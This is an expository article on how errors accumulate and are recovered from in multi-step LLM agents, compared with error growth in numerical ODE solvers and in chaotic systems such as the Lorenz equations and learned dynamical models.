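# Error accumulation and recovery in long-horizon AI agents: a dynamical systems view

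## How mistakes accumulate in a multi-step task

Error accumulation is the build-up of mistakes in a process where each step starts from the result of the one before. It is a familiar problem in numerical analysis, where a computer that calculates an orbit in small time steps adds a slight inaccuracy at each step. It also arises with AI agents. An agent is a model, usually a large language model (LLM), that acts in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, sees the result, and chooses again. A long task can repeat this loop hundreds of times. Whether the agent finishes depends partly on how many mistakes it makes and partly on their effects, since some disappear within a step or two and others ruin all the work that depends on them.

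### An agent in the wrong folder

A trajectory is the full sequence of states, actions and observations in one run. *Wink* (2026), a paper on correcting coding agents mid-run, describes a loop in which the model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the whole trajectory so far, and the result of that action is then added to the trajectory. A false statement at step 3 is therefore part of the input at step 4, and is still there at step 40 unless something removes it. Besides this text, the state includes everything else that affects what happens next, such as the files and databases the agent has changed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as something the agent can observe only in part.

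*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that failed because of that partial view. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing repository, a project folder whose history the program Git tracks. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent wrongly assumed it had worked. Probably the search found nothing, in which case a command of that form leaves the agent in its current folder and raises no error. From step 7 to step 22, the agent wrote every page of the site in the wrong place, with no error message. When it tried to save the work at step 23, Git reported that the folder was not a repository.

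By one count, the website run had a single decisive mistake, at step 2, and the pages themselves may have been good. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines step accuracy in a similar way. A step counts as correct if it makes the right update to the state it started from, even if that state was already wrong. A one-step error is a failure to make that update. The accumulated error is the total deviation of the current state from where it should be. In the website run, the accumulated error grew with every page while the one-step errors stayed at or near zero. Zhao and colleagues place the point of no return at step 6, but they mean only that the agent did not recover after it. Copying the finished pages into the right folder might still have saved the task.

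### The argument that long tasks are hopeless

The best-known case for pessimism comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and professor at New York University. It concerns text, which an LLM produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun pictures all possible texts as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has some probability e of stepping outside the smaller tree. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

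P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

We can apply the same calculation to an agent's steps instead of tokens. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right and any mistake fails the task, the agent has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of completing a 100-step task. That chance falls below one half at 69 steps and is about 0.004% at 1,000 steps.

Sinha and colleagues solve the same formula for task length. If p is the chance of getting a step right, the longest task an agent completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For small error rates, halving the error rate roughly doubles that length. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look like a small gain on a single-step test, but it increases the length of task an agent can complete half the time from about 69 steps to about 690. So if the formula's assumptions hold, long tasks require very low error rates but aren't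 necessarily out of reach.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the argument's three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every step, errors at different steps are independent, and no error can be undone. LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). In the slides for a later talk, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025), he states this assumption next to the formula but keeps the conclusion that fixing the problem requires a major redesign.

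The same error rate per step can lead to very different completion rates, depending on whether errors are independent. Suppose a model gets every step wrong on 1% of tasks and makes no errors on the rest. Its error rate at each step is still 1%, but it completes 99% of tasks, however long they are. Dependence can also lower the completion rate. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple recurrence in which each past error adds to the chance of the next, so that the failure probability at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the starting rate and c is the strength of the effect. With q at 1% and c at 0.02, the rate at step 100 would be about 7%. Nobody has fitted those numbers to data, and the paper presents the recurrence only as an intuition, but experiments by Sinha and colleagues found that error rates rise during a run.

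The constant rate has its own critics. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only a small share of tokens, around 9% by one measurement they cite, really depends on distant context, and that the others get easier to predict as context builds up. They split the formula in two:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here k is the number of key tokens, e_key their error rate, and e_non the much lower rate for the rest. If a 1,000-token answer had only ten key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the other tokens were error-free, it would be correct about 90% of the time. Reliability on longer texts therefore depends heavily on how k grows with length. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that k grows slowly or levels off, in which case reliability could stop falling, but they concede that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on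 one benchmark. e_non must also shrink towards zero fast enough that the total expected number of errors stays bounded as the text gets longer. Otherwise the probability of a correct answer still drifts to zero, only more slowly.

Wang and colleagues give a more general formula that covers all these cases. They write the chance of getting through N steps without failure as a product of terms (1 − λ_t), where λ_t is the hazard rate, the chance of failing at step t given no earlier failure. This holds however the errors behave. LeCun's formula is the special case in which the hazard rate is constant and every error counts as a failure.

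### Letting the agent recover

Unlike a model writing text in one sitting, an agent gets a result from outside the model after every action, such as an error message, a failed test or a page that looks wrong, which gives it a chance to notice mistakes. The simplest mathematical model of this is a Markov chain with two states, on track and off track. For example, an agent that is on track might go off track with probability 0.01 at each step, and an agent that is off track might get back on with probability 0.2.

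In the long run, the agent goes off track as often as it recovers. If x is the share of time off track, then 0.01(1 − x) = 0.2x, which gives x = 0.01/0.21, or about 5%. The chain settles quickly because the distance from this long-run value is multiplied by 0.79 at each step. The agent is on track with probability 95% after 100 steps, and still 95% after 1,000. With the same error rate but no recovery, the probability after 100 steps is 37%.

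The 37% is still the chance of a run with no errors, but coding agents mostly don't need an error-free run to complete a task. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which LeCun's slides cite in support, proves a version of this result. If a model errs with probability ε per step and recovers with probability at most c, its long-run chance of being right is at most c/(c + ε). With c = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the ceiling is the same 95%. Dziri, Lu and colleagues are pessimistic because by recovery they mean a lucky accident, in which the model processes a wrong intermediate result and happens to land on the right one. That almost never happens in a long multiplication, so c and the ceiling are both close to zero. An agent with a test suite can check its work, so it doesn't have to rely on such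 luck. The disagreement is about how large the recovery rate is relative to the error rate, which algebra alone can't determine.

The two-state chain levels off at 95% only because it allows recovery from every mistake. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as sending a payment or deleting a database that has no backup, so Wang and colleagues add a third state for permanent failure. In their illustrative example, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03 per step, and a contaminated run fails permanently with probability 0.05 per step. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps with no recovery, compared with about 60% when the recovery probability is 0.25. Recovery only slows the decline, however. Extending the same chain to 1,000 steps reduces survival to about 1%, even with recovery.

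The chance of recovery is also unlikely to stay at 0.2 as a mistake gets older. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software, reports that specially trained agents could repair a fault up to 15 steps back but never one 20 or more steps back. Agents in the study tended to patch symptoms once the screenshots that showed the cause had dropped out of working memory. For the agent in the wrong folder, the evidence was 21 steps old by the time Git returned an error.

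### Errors that have a size

Off track is off track in these chains, with no degrees. Many errors do have a size, though. Take a robot that estimates its position by counting wheel turns, and let E(t) be the gap between its estimated and true position after t steps. A simple model of the gap is

E(t+1) = a·E(t) + d

where d is the new error that each step adds and a is the amplification factor, the number that multiplies the existing error in one step. Starting from zero, the error after n steps is d(1 + a + a² + … + a^(n−1)). Three values of a that look almost alike give very different results.

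| Steps | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5d | 10d | 16d |
| 50 | 9.9d | 50d | about 1,160d |
| 100 | 10d | 100d | about 138,000d |

When a is below 1, old errors fade and the total levels off at d/(1 − a). This fading is called contraction. When a is exactly 1, errors add up without fading. When a is above 1, the first errors grow until they outweigh all the later ones. Numerical analysts built a general theory of stability around this distinction.

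After ten steps, the worst case in the table is only about two and a half times the best, so it is hard to tell from a short test which column an agent belongs in. Greater care at each step also helps far less in the last column than in the others. Halving d halves every entry, but with a = 1.1 the error grows back to the original entry about seven steps later.

The recurrence is crude because it assumes every new error pushes in the same direction. Errors of random sign partly cancel, so with a = 1, a typical total after 100 steps would be closer to 10d than 100d. The recurrence also assumes that a never changes, but no real error grows by 10% per step forever.

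Still, the middle column does occur in real systems. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) examines recurrent networks, which update an internal state with each new input, on tasks where that state must track which of several situations holds. The paper proves that affine models, a common class of these networks, cannot shrink errors along the directions that distinguish the situations if they can preserve every situation. In those directions, a equals 1. Small errors accumulate until they exceed the margin between situations, and the network then identifies the wrong one. Networks whose update depends on their current state can shrink these errors, and they kept track on sequences far longer than those they were trained on.

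That case also shows how the two kinds of model fit together. The chain describes all-or-nothing failure, such as an agent working in the wrong folder, and the recurrence describes graded deviation, such as a robot drifting three centimetres off its path. Neither can replace the other, because being in the wrong folder is not a matter of degree and the robot's drift is not in itself a failure. A tolerance connects the two models by setting how much deviation counts as failure. If the robot can tolerate an error of up to 50d, it reaches that limit at step 50 when a = 1, at step 19 when a = 1.1, and never when a = 0.9.

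An agent's chance of passing a coding task's tests can fall gradually, even though the final result is either pass or fail. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this chance in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* by restarting coding agents many times from intermediate points of their own failed runs and counting how often they went on to succeed. They found both cliffs, where one drop accounts for at least half of the total loss, and erosion, where the loss is more spread out. Their measure is a probability of success rather than the size of an error, so it can't simply replace E(t) in the recurrence.

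### Three things to measure

Using either model requires measuring how often errors enter, which is e in the chain and d (strictly, how much error enters) in the recurrence. It also requires measuring how existing errors grow or cause new ones, and how fast they are removed. The recurrence combines growth and removal into a single number, a, so a alone can't show how large each one is. For example, if an agent's errors grow by 20% a step but its checks remove a quarter of the accumulated error each time, then a = 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9. The agent looks stable, but without the checks a would be 1.2 and its errors would keep growing.

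Success rates alone can't separate the error rate from the recovery rate either. The agent that errs at 1% of steps and recovers with probability 0.2 spends about 5% of its time off track, as does one that errs at 0.2% of steps and recovers with probability 0.04. The two would score the same on long tasks, but the first makes more mistakes and recovers from each in five steps on average, compared with 25 for the second. A test suite that caught errors sooner would shorten the second agent's recovery from each mistake much more than the first's, but the final scores wouldn't show which agent would benefit more.

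## Error growth in numerical integration

A differential equation gives the rate at which something changes, such as the acceleration of a planet at each point of its orbit. Most of these equations have no exact solution that anyone can write as a formula, so a computer starts from a known state and moves forward in small steps of time. The simplest recipe, which Leonhard Euler published in 1768, treats the rate of change as constant during each step. For an equation y′ = f(y), where y′ is the rate of change of y, a step of length h is

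y(n+1) = y(n) + h·f(y(n))

The explicit Euler method starts each step from the result of the previous one, including any error in it, as an agent does. Mathematicians can prove a bound on the method's total error, but they can't do the same for an agent.

### Local and global error

For the equation y′ = y, starting from 1 with steps of 0.1, the first Euler step gives 1.1. The true value is 1.1052, so the error is 0.0052. The second step gives 1.21 against a true value of 1.2214, an error of 0.0114. The second step itself added half of this error, 0.0057, since an exact solution starting from 1.1 would have reached 1.2157. The other half is the first step's error, which the equation enlarged from 0.0052 to 0.0057.

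Numerical analysts call the error added in a single step the local error, or the local truncation error when it comes from the formula rather than from rounding, and they call the total the global error. In an agent's run, these are the one-step error and the accumulated error. Shampine (2004), in *Error Estimation and Control for ODEs*, recommends thinking of every global error as a new local error plus the earlier errors, as later steps have grown or shrunk them.

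The order of a method describes how quickly its errors shrink as the step size h decreases. For a method of order p, the local error is roughly proportional to h^(p+1). Explicit Euler has order 1, so halving the step cuts each local error to about a quarter. It also doubles the number of steps, so the global error only halves. With a fourth-order method, halving the step cuts the global error to about a sixteenth.

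### The classical bound

The standard bound on the global error needs two assumptions. One is that f has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that the rates of change at two states a distance δ apart differ by at most Lδ. The gap between two exact solutions can then grow by a factor of at most e^(Lt) in time t. The other is that the method adds at most τ of local error per unit of time, or τh in a step of length h. Hairer, Nørsett and Wanner, in the textbook section *Error Estimation and Convergence for RK Methods*, carry each local error forward to the end of the run and add up the results:

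1. A step that ends at time s adds an error of at most τh.
2. By the end of the run, at time T, that error has grown to at most τh·e^(L(T−s)).
3. The sum over all steps is at most τ times the area under the curve e^(L(T−s)) between s = 0 and s = T.
4. That area is (e^(LT) − 1)/L.

So

global error ≤ (τ/L)(e^(LT) − 1)

In terms of the earlier recurrence, the amplification factor a is e^(Lh) and the new error d is τh. The bound guarantees that a small enough step makes the global error over a fixed time T arbitrarily small. It is much less informative for a long run with a fixed step, because the exponential soon becomes very large.

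The actual error is often far below the bound. For example, points that circle a centre at one turn per unit of time have velocities proportional to their distance from the centre, which gives L = 2π. After ten turns, the bound allows an error of about 3 × 10^26 τ. But any two of these points stay the same distance apart, so old errors don't grow and the total error is at most 10τ. Iserles and Söderlind (1993), in *Global Bounds on Numerical Error for Ordinary Differential Equations*, call the classical bounds "much too large" for most systems of practical interest.

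The Lipschitz constant L measures how much two rates of change differ, but not whether the difference makes the solutions converge or diverge. Running an equation backwards in time replaces f with −f and leaves L the same, so a bound based on L has to cover both cases. For example, the solutions of y′ = −10y converge, while those of its reverse, y′ = 10y, diverge exponentially, even though L = 10 for both equations.

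### A growth rate that can be negative

Germund Dahlquist solved this problem in a 1958 thesis, and Sergei Lozinskii introduced the same idea that year. As *The logarithmic norm. History and modern theory*, a survey by Gustaf Söderlind, explains, Dahlquist wanted error bounds that distinguish forward from reverse time. The replacement for L is the one-sided Lipschitz constant μ, the smallest number for which

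⟨u − v, f(u) − f(v)⟩ ≤ μ|u − v|²

for all states u and v. The angle brackets are a dot product, which is negative when the difference in rates pulls u and v together. The distance between two solutions then grows by a factor of at most e^(μt), and if μ is negative it shrinks.

For a linear equation y′ = Ay, where A is a matrix, μ is the logarithmic norm of A. This is the limit of (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to zero, where I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The circling points have μ = 0, and y′ = −10y has μ = −10. Nicholas Higham's explainer *What Is the Logarithmic Norm?* (2022) notes that a bound based on the ordinary norm always increases with time, while one based on the logarithmic norm can decay.

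Hairer, Nørsett and Wanner prove that the classical bound still holds with μ in place of L, apart from a small correction when μ is negative. If μ = −m, the bound becomes (τ/m)(1 − e^(−mT)), which never exceeds τ/m. Neumaier (1993), in *Global, rigorous and realistic bounds for the solution of dissipative differential equations*, proves a version for individual steps. If the equation multiplies old errors by at most a < 1 during every step, and each step adds at most r, the accumulated error never exceeds the larger of r/(1 − a) and the initial error. For y′ = −10y with steps of 0.05, a is about 0.61, so the error in a run that starts without any stays within about 2.5r, however many steps the run takes.

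Errors can accumulate without bound if they contract only on average rather than during every step. *Global errors of numerical ODE solvers and Lyapunov's theory of stability* (Viswanath, 2001) constructs an equation in which stretches of decay alternate with ever longer stretches of growth. Its Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which nearby solutions separate, is −1, so each individual error eventually fades. Yet the worst-case accumulated error keeps reaching exponentially higher peaks, because each stretch of growth amplifies the errors made just before it more than the previous stretch did.

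Viswanath proves that the accumulated error stays bounded when a solution settles at a stable resting point, and grows at most linearly with time when the solution settles into a stable repeating cycle. In the second case, errors that push the state off the cycle die out, but errors in timing persist and add up.

The value of μ also depends on how one measures distance. Suppose x′ = −x + 10z and z′ = −z. An error of 1 in z causes an error in x that climbs to about 3.7 before fading. With ordinary straight-line distance, μ is 4, which suggests exponential growth. If one unit of z counts as 100 units of distance, μ is −0.95 and every error, measured this way, shrinks from the start. This is because the heavier weight on z includes the later effect on x in the size of the original error.

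### Unstable problems and unstable methods

The discussion so far covers how the equation itself affects errors. A numerical method can also add an instability that the equation lacks. When explicit Euler with step size h is applied to y′ = −10y, each step multiplies y by 1 − 10h and multiplies the gap between two computed runs by the same number. The table compares this with the exact solution.

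| Step size h | Exact factor per step | Explicit Euler factor | Size of a gap of 1 after 20 Euler steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| 0.15 | 0.22 | −0.5 | 0.000001 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | −1.5 | about 3,300 |

At h = 0.25, the equation would remove 92% of any gap in one step. Euler's method steps toward zero but overshoots so far that it lands farther away on the other side. The next step overshoots back by even more.

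Neumaier's theorem is still true, but its assumption that every local error stays below r fails here. At this step size, each step adds a local error of about 1.6 times the current value of y, so the local errors grow with the computed solution. A step that is harmless near the correct solution can therefore add a large error far from it.

The implicit Euler method avoids the overshoot by using the rate of change at the end of the step instead of the beginning. On the same equation its factor is 1/(1 + 10h), which is always below 1. However, the computer has to solve an equation at every step to find the end point. Shampine considers this well worth the extra work for "stiff" problems, in which stability forces explicit methods to take far smaller steps than accuracy requires.

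Conversely, a numerical method can make an unstable problem look stable. The gap between two solutions of y′ = 10y grows by a factor of 12 every 0.25 units of time, but implicit Euler with that step size multiplies the gap by −0.67 at each step, so the computed solutions converge.

A Complexity Explorer lecture shows that a numerical method's instability can look like real physics. A good solver keeps the simulated outer planets in their orbits, a slightly worse one makes them oscillate, and a worse one still throws Jupiter out of the solar system. A passing star could also eject Jupiter, so the simulated orbits alone are not enough to identify the solver as the cause. The lecturer advises keeping the equations the same and changing the step size, the solver and the precision of the arithmetic. If the result changes, it came at least partly from the method.

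### Random and systematic errors

Computers store only a limited number of digits, so nearly every operation adds a rounding error. If the equation neither amplifies nor damps errors, the total depends on whether they cancel. After n steps, errors of typical size ε and random sign add up to about ε√n, while a constant bias b adds up to bn. The bias exceeds the random part after about (ε/b)² steps. If the bias is a thousand times smaller than the typical random error, this takes about a million steps, so a short test would probably miss it.

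Hairer, McLachlan and Razakarivony (2008), in *Achieving Brouwer's Law with Implicit Runge–Kutta Methods*, found such a bias in a standard solver. They made the step so small that rounding was the only significant source of error, then tracked the energy of a simulated system whose true energy is constant. The error grew like the square root of time, a pattern known as Brouwer's law, until about time 10,000, or more than 200,000 steps. Linear growth then dominated, although the bias was only 0.0003 of a unit in the last stored digit per step.

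The linear error growth had two causes. The solver used rounded versions of the method's coefficients, with the same rounding at every step, and it stopped an inner calculation slightly too early, which left errors that tended to point the same way. Correcting either fault alone still left linear growth on very long runs. Correcting both restored the square-root law and increased computing time by 17% to 19%. The remaining errors in the inner calculation were sometimes several units in the last digit, far larger than the original bias, but they no longer tended to point the same way.

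The growth rate of rounding error can change during a run. *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics* (2022) measured this error by running a simulated solar system forward and then backward for the same number of steps, which would return it exactly to its starting point without rounding. The energy error grew as the square root of time. The error in the size of Mercury's orbit grew as time squared for about three billion steps, then slowed to the square root of time.

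### Keeping a planet in its orbit

The formula's own errors can also be systematic. When explicit Euler simulates a single planet orbiting a star, it adds a little energy to the orbit at every step, so the energy error grows linearly with time. The orbital period depends on the energy, so the error in the period also grows steadily, which makes the position error grow with the square of time.

Symplectic methods prevent the energy drift. They preserve a geometric property of frictionless motion, which for a pendulum means that any patch of possible states keeps its area in the plane of position and momentum. The simplest one, symplectic Euler, updates the planet's velocity first and then moves the planet with the new velocity, whereas explicit Euler uses the old one. The energy error then stays bounded, although the simulated planet still runs slightly fast or slow. It does so by a roughly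 constant amount, so its position error grows only linearly.

Hairer, Lubich and Wanner compare explicit Euler and symplectic Euler on a planetary orbit in *Examples and Numerical Experiments*, the opening chapter of their textbook on geometric integration. Over about 32 orbits, explicit Euler took 400,000 steps and still spiralled outwards to a completely wrong answer. Symplectic Euler took 4,000 steps, each a hundred times longer, and kept the planet in orbit, though it distorted the ellipse and slowly rotated it. Both methods have order 1, so as the step gets smaller, their local errors shrink at the same rate. They behave differently over long runs because those errors affect the energy differently, which a score for single-step accuracy would not measure.

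### Rejecting a bad step

Most general-purpose solvers adjust the step size h using an estimate of the local error at each step. Hairer, Nørsett and Wanner describe the procedure in *Practical Error Estimation and Step Size Selection*. The solver computes two approximations of different order, usually from the same evaluations of f to save work. The difference between them estimates the error of the less accurate one. If the estimate is within the user's tolerance, the solver accepts the step. Otherwise it discards the result and retries from the start of the step with a smaller h.

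The known order tells the solver how much smaller h should be. If the local error is proportional to h^(p+1), the step should change by a factor of

(tolerance / estimated error)^(1/(p+1))

If a fourth-order formula has an estimated error 32 times the tolerance, the solver multiplies the step size by (1/32)^(1/5), or one half. Solvers usually also multiply by a safety factor of 0.8 or 0.9, since a failed step wastes work. They use the same calculation to lengthen the step when the error is well below the tolerance, but limit how quickly the step can grow. Söderlind and others have since redesigned these rules with feedback control theory, treating the step size as the setting to adjust and the estimated error as the measurement.

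This procedure also protects against unstable methods. When explicit Euler overshoots on y′ = −10y, the overshoot appears as a large local error, so the solver rejects the step and shortens it. The procedure does not give the same protection when the problem itself is unstable. Shampine notes that solvers do not control the global error, although users generally assume they do. The equation determines how past errors spread, and by the time a solver reaches a given point, it may already have made errors that rule out the accuracy the user wants.

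Shampine suggests occasionally re-solving the whole problem with a stricter tolerance and comparing the answers, but even this can mislead. On one simple problem, a professional-quality solver returned identical answers for every tolerance from 10^−2 to 10^−7. On another, tightening the tolerance from 10^−4 to 10^−5 made the maximum error eight times larger.

### What carries over to agents

The distinctions between new and inherited error and between problem and method both apply directly to agents. A codebase does not get worse by itself, but an agent that rewrites three working modules in response to one failed test may leave more faults than it found, much as Euler's method overshoots zero. Running different agents on the same task, or the same agent with smaller permitted edits, would help to show whether the instability comes from the task or the agent. An agent that misreads a specification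 the same way at every step has a systematic error, which more steps will not average out.

Step rejection carries over less well, because it depends on the known order of the method. Splitting an agent's task into pieces half the size may reduce the errors in each piece, but no theorem guarantees this or gives the size of the reduction. Comparing two attempts is also less informative for an agent, because two attempts by a language model can agree when both contain the same mistake. A solver's two formulas have errors that shrink at different known rates, so their difference is a good estimate of the larger error when the step is small enough. A solver can also discard a rejected step and lose only computing time, since nothing outside its memory has changed, but an agent may have already changed something outside its memory, for example by sending an email.

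The bounds require a distance between states. A robot arm has an obvious one, in centimetres or degrees, but a software project does not. Counting changed characters would treat a one-character edit to a comment, which has no effect on the program, the same as a one-character edit to a file path, which can stop the program from running. The chance of success, as Shen and colleagues measured it, can't serve as the distance either, because two projects with the same chance can have different faults. Without a suitable distance, L and μ have no definite values for a coding agent. Even if there were one, choosing a different distance could turn apparent error growth into contraction, as the example of x and z shows.

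## Error growth in chaotic systems

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations for a much simplified model of convection, the motion of a fluid heated from below:

x′ = σ(y − x)

y′ = x(ρ − z) − y

z′ = xy − βz

At the standard settings of σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, the state (x, y, z) never settles down or repeats. It circles one centre a few times, crosses over to circle another, and returns after an irregular number of turns. A plot of its path looks like a butterfly's wings. This shape is the system's attractor, the bounded set of states that trajectories approach and then stay close to.

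The equations are deterministic, but tiny differences soon become large. Stochastic Lifestyle's *How chaotic is chaos?*, a blog post on claims to forecast chaotic systems, compares a run with σ = 10 to one with σ = 10.000000000000001. The two curves coincide until about t = 45 and are unrelated after that.

### How long a prediction lasts

If two trajectories start a tiny distance δ(0) apart, the gap after time t is on average about δ(0)·e^(λt). The rate λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, which has the exact definition

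λ = limit of (1/t)·ln(δ(t)/δ(0))

where the initial gap shrinks to zero first and t then grows without limit. A chaotic system is one that stays within bounds and has a positive λ. For the Lorenz equations λ is about 0.906, so a small gap grows about 2.5-fold per unit of time. In the earlier recurrence, the amplification factor a for a step of length h would be e^(λh), but only on average. On some parts of the attractor gaps grow much faster, and on others they shrink.

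A system with three variables has three Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction. The other two for the Lorenz equations are 0 and about −14.6. The zero exponent applies along the direction of travel, since a trajectory that starts slightly ahead of another stays slightly ahead. The negative exponent means a push away from the attractor shrinks by a factor of about two million per unit of time. This contraction doesn't make the system predictable, because almost every error also has a component in the growing direction.

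Suppose a forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerance. Setting δ(0)·e^(λT) equal to the tolerance and solving for T gives

prediction time = (1/λ)·ln(tolerance/initial error)

With a tolerance of 1, the formula gives a prediction time of 7.6 units for an initial error of 10^−3, 15.2 for 10^−6 and 30.5 for 10^−12. Each tenfold gain in initial accuracy always adds only about 2.5 units. If the change to σ counts as an initial error of 10^−15 and the tolerance is 10, the formula gives about 41, close to the 45 in the blog post's plot. Predicting much further ahead requires either far more digits or new observations along the way to correct the state.

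### Why measured growth slows down

The gap between two trajectories can't grow larger than the attractor. Once they are as far apart as two states picked at random, they are as likely to move closer as to separate, and the average gap stops growing. This is called saturation, and on the Lorenz attractor it happens at a distance of about 20.

The definition of λ takes the limit of small perturbations before the limit of long times because gaps saturate. If a researcher fixes the size of the perturbation and measures for longer, the estimated growth rate falls towards zero, even though the system is just as chaotic. The table shows the rates this measurement would give if gaps grew at a rate of exactly 0.906 until they reached 20.

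| Initial gap | Rate over 10 time units | Rate over 50 | Rate over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

A growth rate therefore means little unless we also know the size of the perturbation and the length of the measurement. The same is true of Lyapunov-style measurements on language models, where changing even one word may be a large perturbation.

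### True trajectories near false ones

With its default settings, the solver in the blog post diverges from the correct Lorenz trajectory at around t = 20. A run to t = 100 is therefore wrong for most of its length, but its plot still has the Lorenz system's butterfly shape. One explanation is the shadowing lemma, a theorem about systems in which small errors grow.

Take a system that doubles its state at every step, and a computer that adds an error of at most d each time. Measured against the true trajectory from the same start, the error after n steps can reach d(2^n − 1). But a different true trajectory may fit better. The gap e between the computed run and any true trajectory obeys e(t+1) = 2e(t) + d(t), where d(t) is the new error at step t. If the true trajectory starts at a gap of

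e(0) = −(d(0)/2 + d(1)/4 + d(2)/8 + …)

then this initial shift cancels all the later errors in advance. The shift is never larger than d, and the gap never exceeds d however long the run. In directions that contract, no such trick is necessary, since old errors fade by themselves.

The lemma combines these two arguments for uniformly hyperbolic systems, where every direction except the direction of travel either stretches or contracts, at rates bounded away from zero everywhere on the attractor. If the step errors are small enough, the computed run stays close to some true trajectory for all time. That trajectory obeys the same equations but starts from a slightly different state, so a forecaster can't use it to predict what follows from today's weather.

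Shadowing can fail when a direction contracts for a while and then expands. Suppose errors halve for 20 steps and then double for 20 steps, and the computer makes one error of size d at the turning point. By step 40 that error is about a million times larger. Shifting the starting point could cancel it, but the shift shrinks about a millionfold by the turning point, so it would have to be about a million times d. Even the best choice of shift leaves the true trajectory about half a million times d from the computed one at some step. Mathematicians found in the 1990s that this happens in systems with a Lyapunov exponent that, measured over finite times, fluctuates around zero, and they expect it to be common in systems with many variables. For a related class of systems, in which the number of expanding directions varies from place to place, *Unstable dimension variability and synchronization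 of chaotic systems* concludes that models are reliable only for statistical predictions, such as averages and fluctuations.

Even very simple systems can lack the shadowing property. Coven, Kan and Yorke (1988), in *Pseudo-Orbit Shadowing in the Family of Tent Maps*, studied functions on an interval whose graph is a tent with sides of slope s and −s. Shadowing holds for almost every s between √2 and 2, but each of those slopes has others arbitrarily close to it for which shadowing fails. In every case, a computed run still lies close to a true trajectory of a tent map with the same or a slightly larger slope.

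The Lorenz equations are not uniformly hyperbolic, so the shadowing lemma doesn't cover them. Researchers have still found true trajectories that stay close to particular computed runs for around 100,000 time units, if they allow the true trajectory to run slightly ahead or behind. *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE* (Corless, 2025) lists as an open problem why long computed runs of chaotic systems in general usually have correct statistics.

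### Learning a chaotic system from data

A solver starts from the right equations, whereas a neural network that learns a system from recorded data only approximates them. The network's predictions can be accurate in two ways. They have pointwise accuracy if they follow a particular trajectory, which is possible only for a limited time, and statistical accuracy if they spend the right share of time in each part of the attractor. Mathematicians call this long-run distribution the invariant measure because the system's motion leaves it unchanged.

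Low one-step error does not guarantee realistic long trajectories. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained networks on 10,000 points from a Lorenz trajectory. One network had an average relative error below 5% on 8,000 test points, but its long trajectories looked unlike almost any true one. They then trained networks of the same types to match the system's derivatives as well. These derivatives form the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in each variable affects the next state, and therefore how much a small error in any direction is amplified.

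| Network type | Training target | Distance from true long-run distribution | Error in the three Lyapunov exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Values only | 19.0 | 9.7 |
| Fully connected | Values and derivatives | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| Residual | Values only | 1.4 | 10.9 |
| Residual | Values and derivatives | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Fourier neural operator | Values only | 10.5 | 22.2 |
| Fourier neural operator | Values and derivatives | 1.3 | 0.05 |

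Two functions can have nearly equal values and very different derivatives. For example, adding 0.001·sin(10,000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10. The networks that Park and colleagues trained on values alone got the positive Lyapunov exponent roughly right but the negative one wrong, so they mispredicted how quickly the system returns to its attractor after a push. Adding training data from off the attractor did not fix the statistics.

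Shadowing explains part of the improvement. Park and colleagues prove that if a model's values and derivatives both stay close to the truth along its own trajectory, and the system is uniformly hyperbolic, then a true trajectory shadows the model's. The model's statistics are then right if the shadow is a typical trajectory, but it may not be. For example, a trajectory of the Lorenz equations that starts at (0, 0, 0) stays there forever, so its statistics don't match those of the butterfly-shaped attractor. On a modified tent map with atypical shadows, a network that had learned the derivatives well still produced the wrong statistics.

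True derivatives are rarely available outside simulations. In *Watch your neighbors*, Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026) instead train the model to move and stretch groups of nearby points in the recorded data as the real system does. This made the model's derivatives much more accurate, even with noisy data, and its long-run statistics were about as good as those from methods that target statistics directly.

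One of those methods is DySLIM, which adds a penalty to training when the model's distribution of states differs from the true one. Schiff, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested it on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos in a quantity that varies along a line. Without the penalty, a model trained on gradually longer stretches of trajectory became inaccurate soon after passing the length it had trained on, and its values then blew up. Another, trained to correct states that contained its own errors, drifted onto a different attractor. Adding the penalty fixed both problems. It can't replace ordinary training, because a model that never changes the state would also preserve the distribution.

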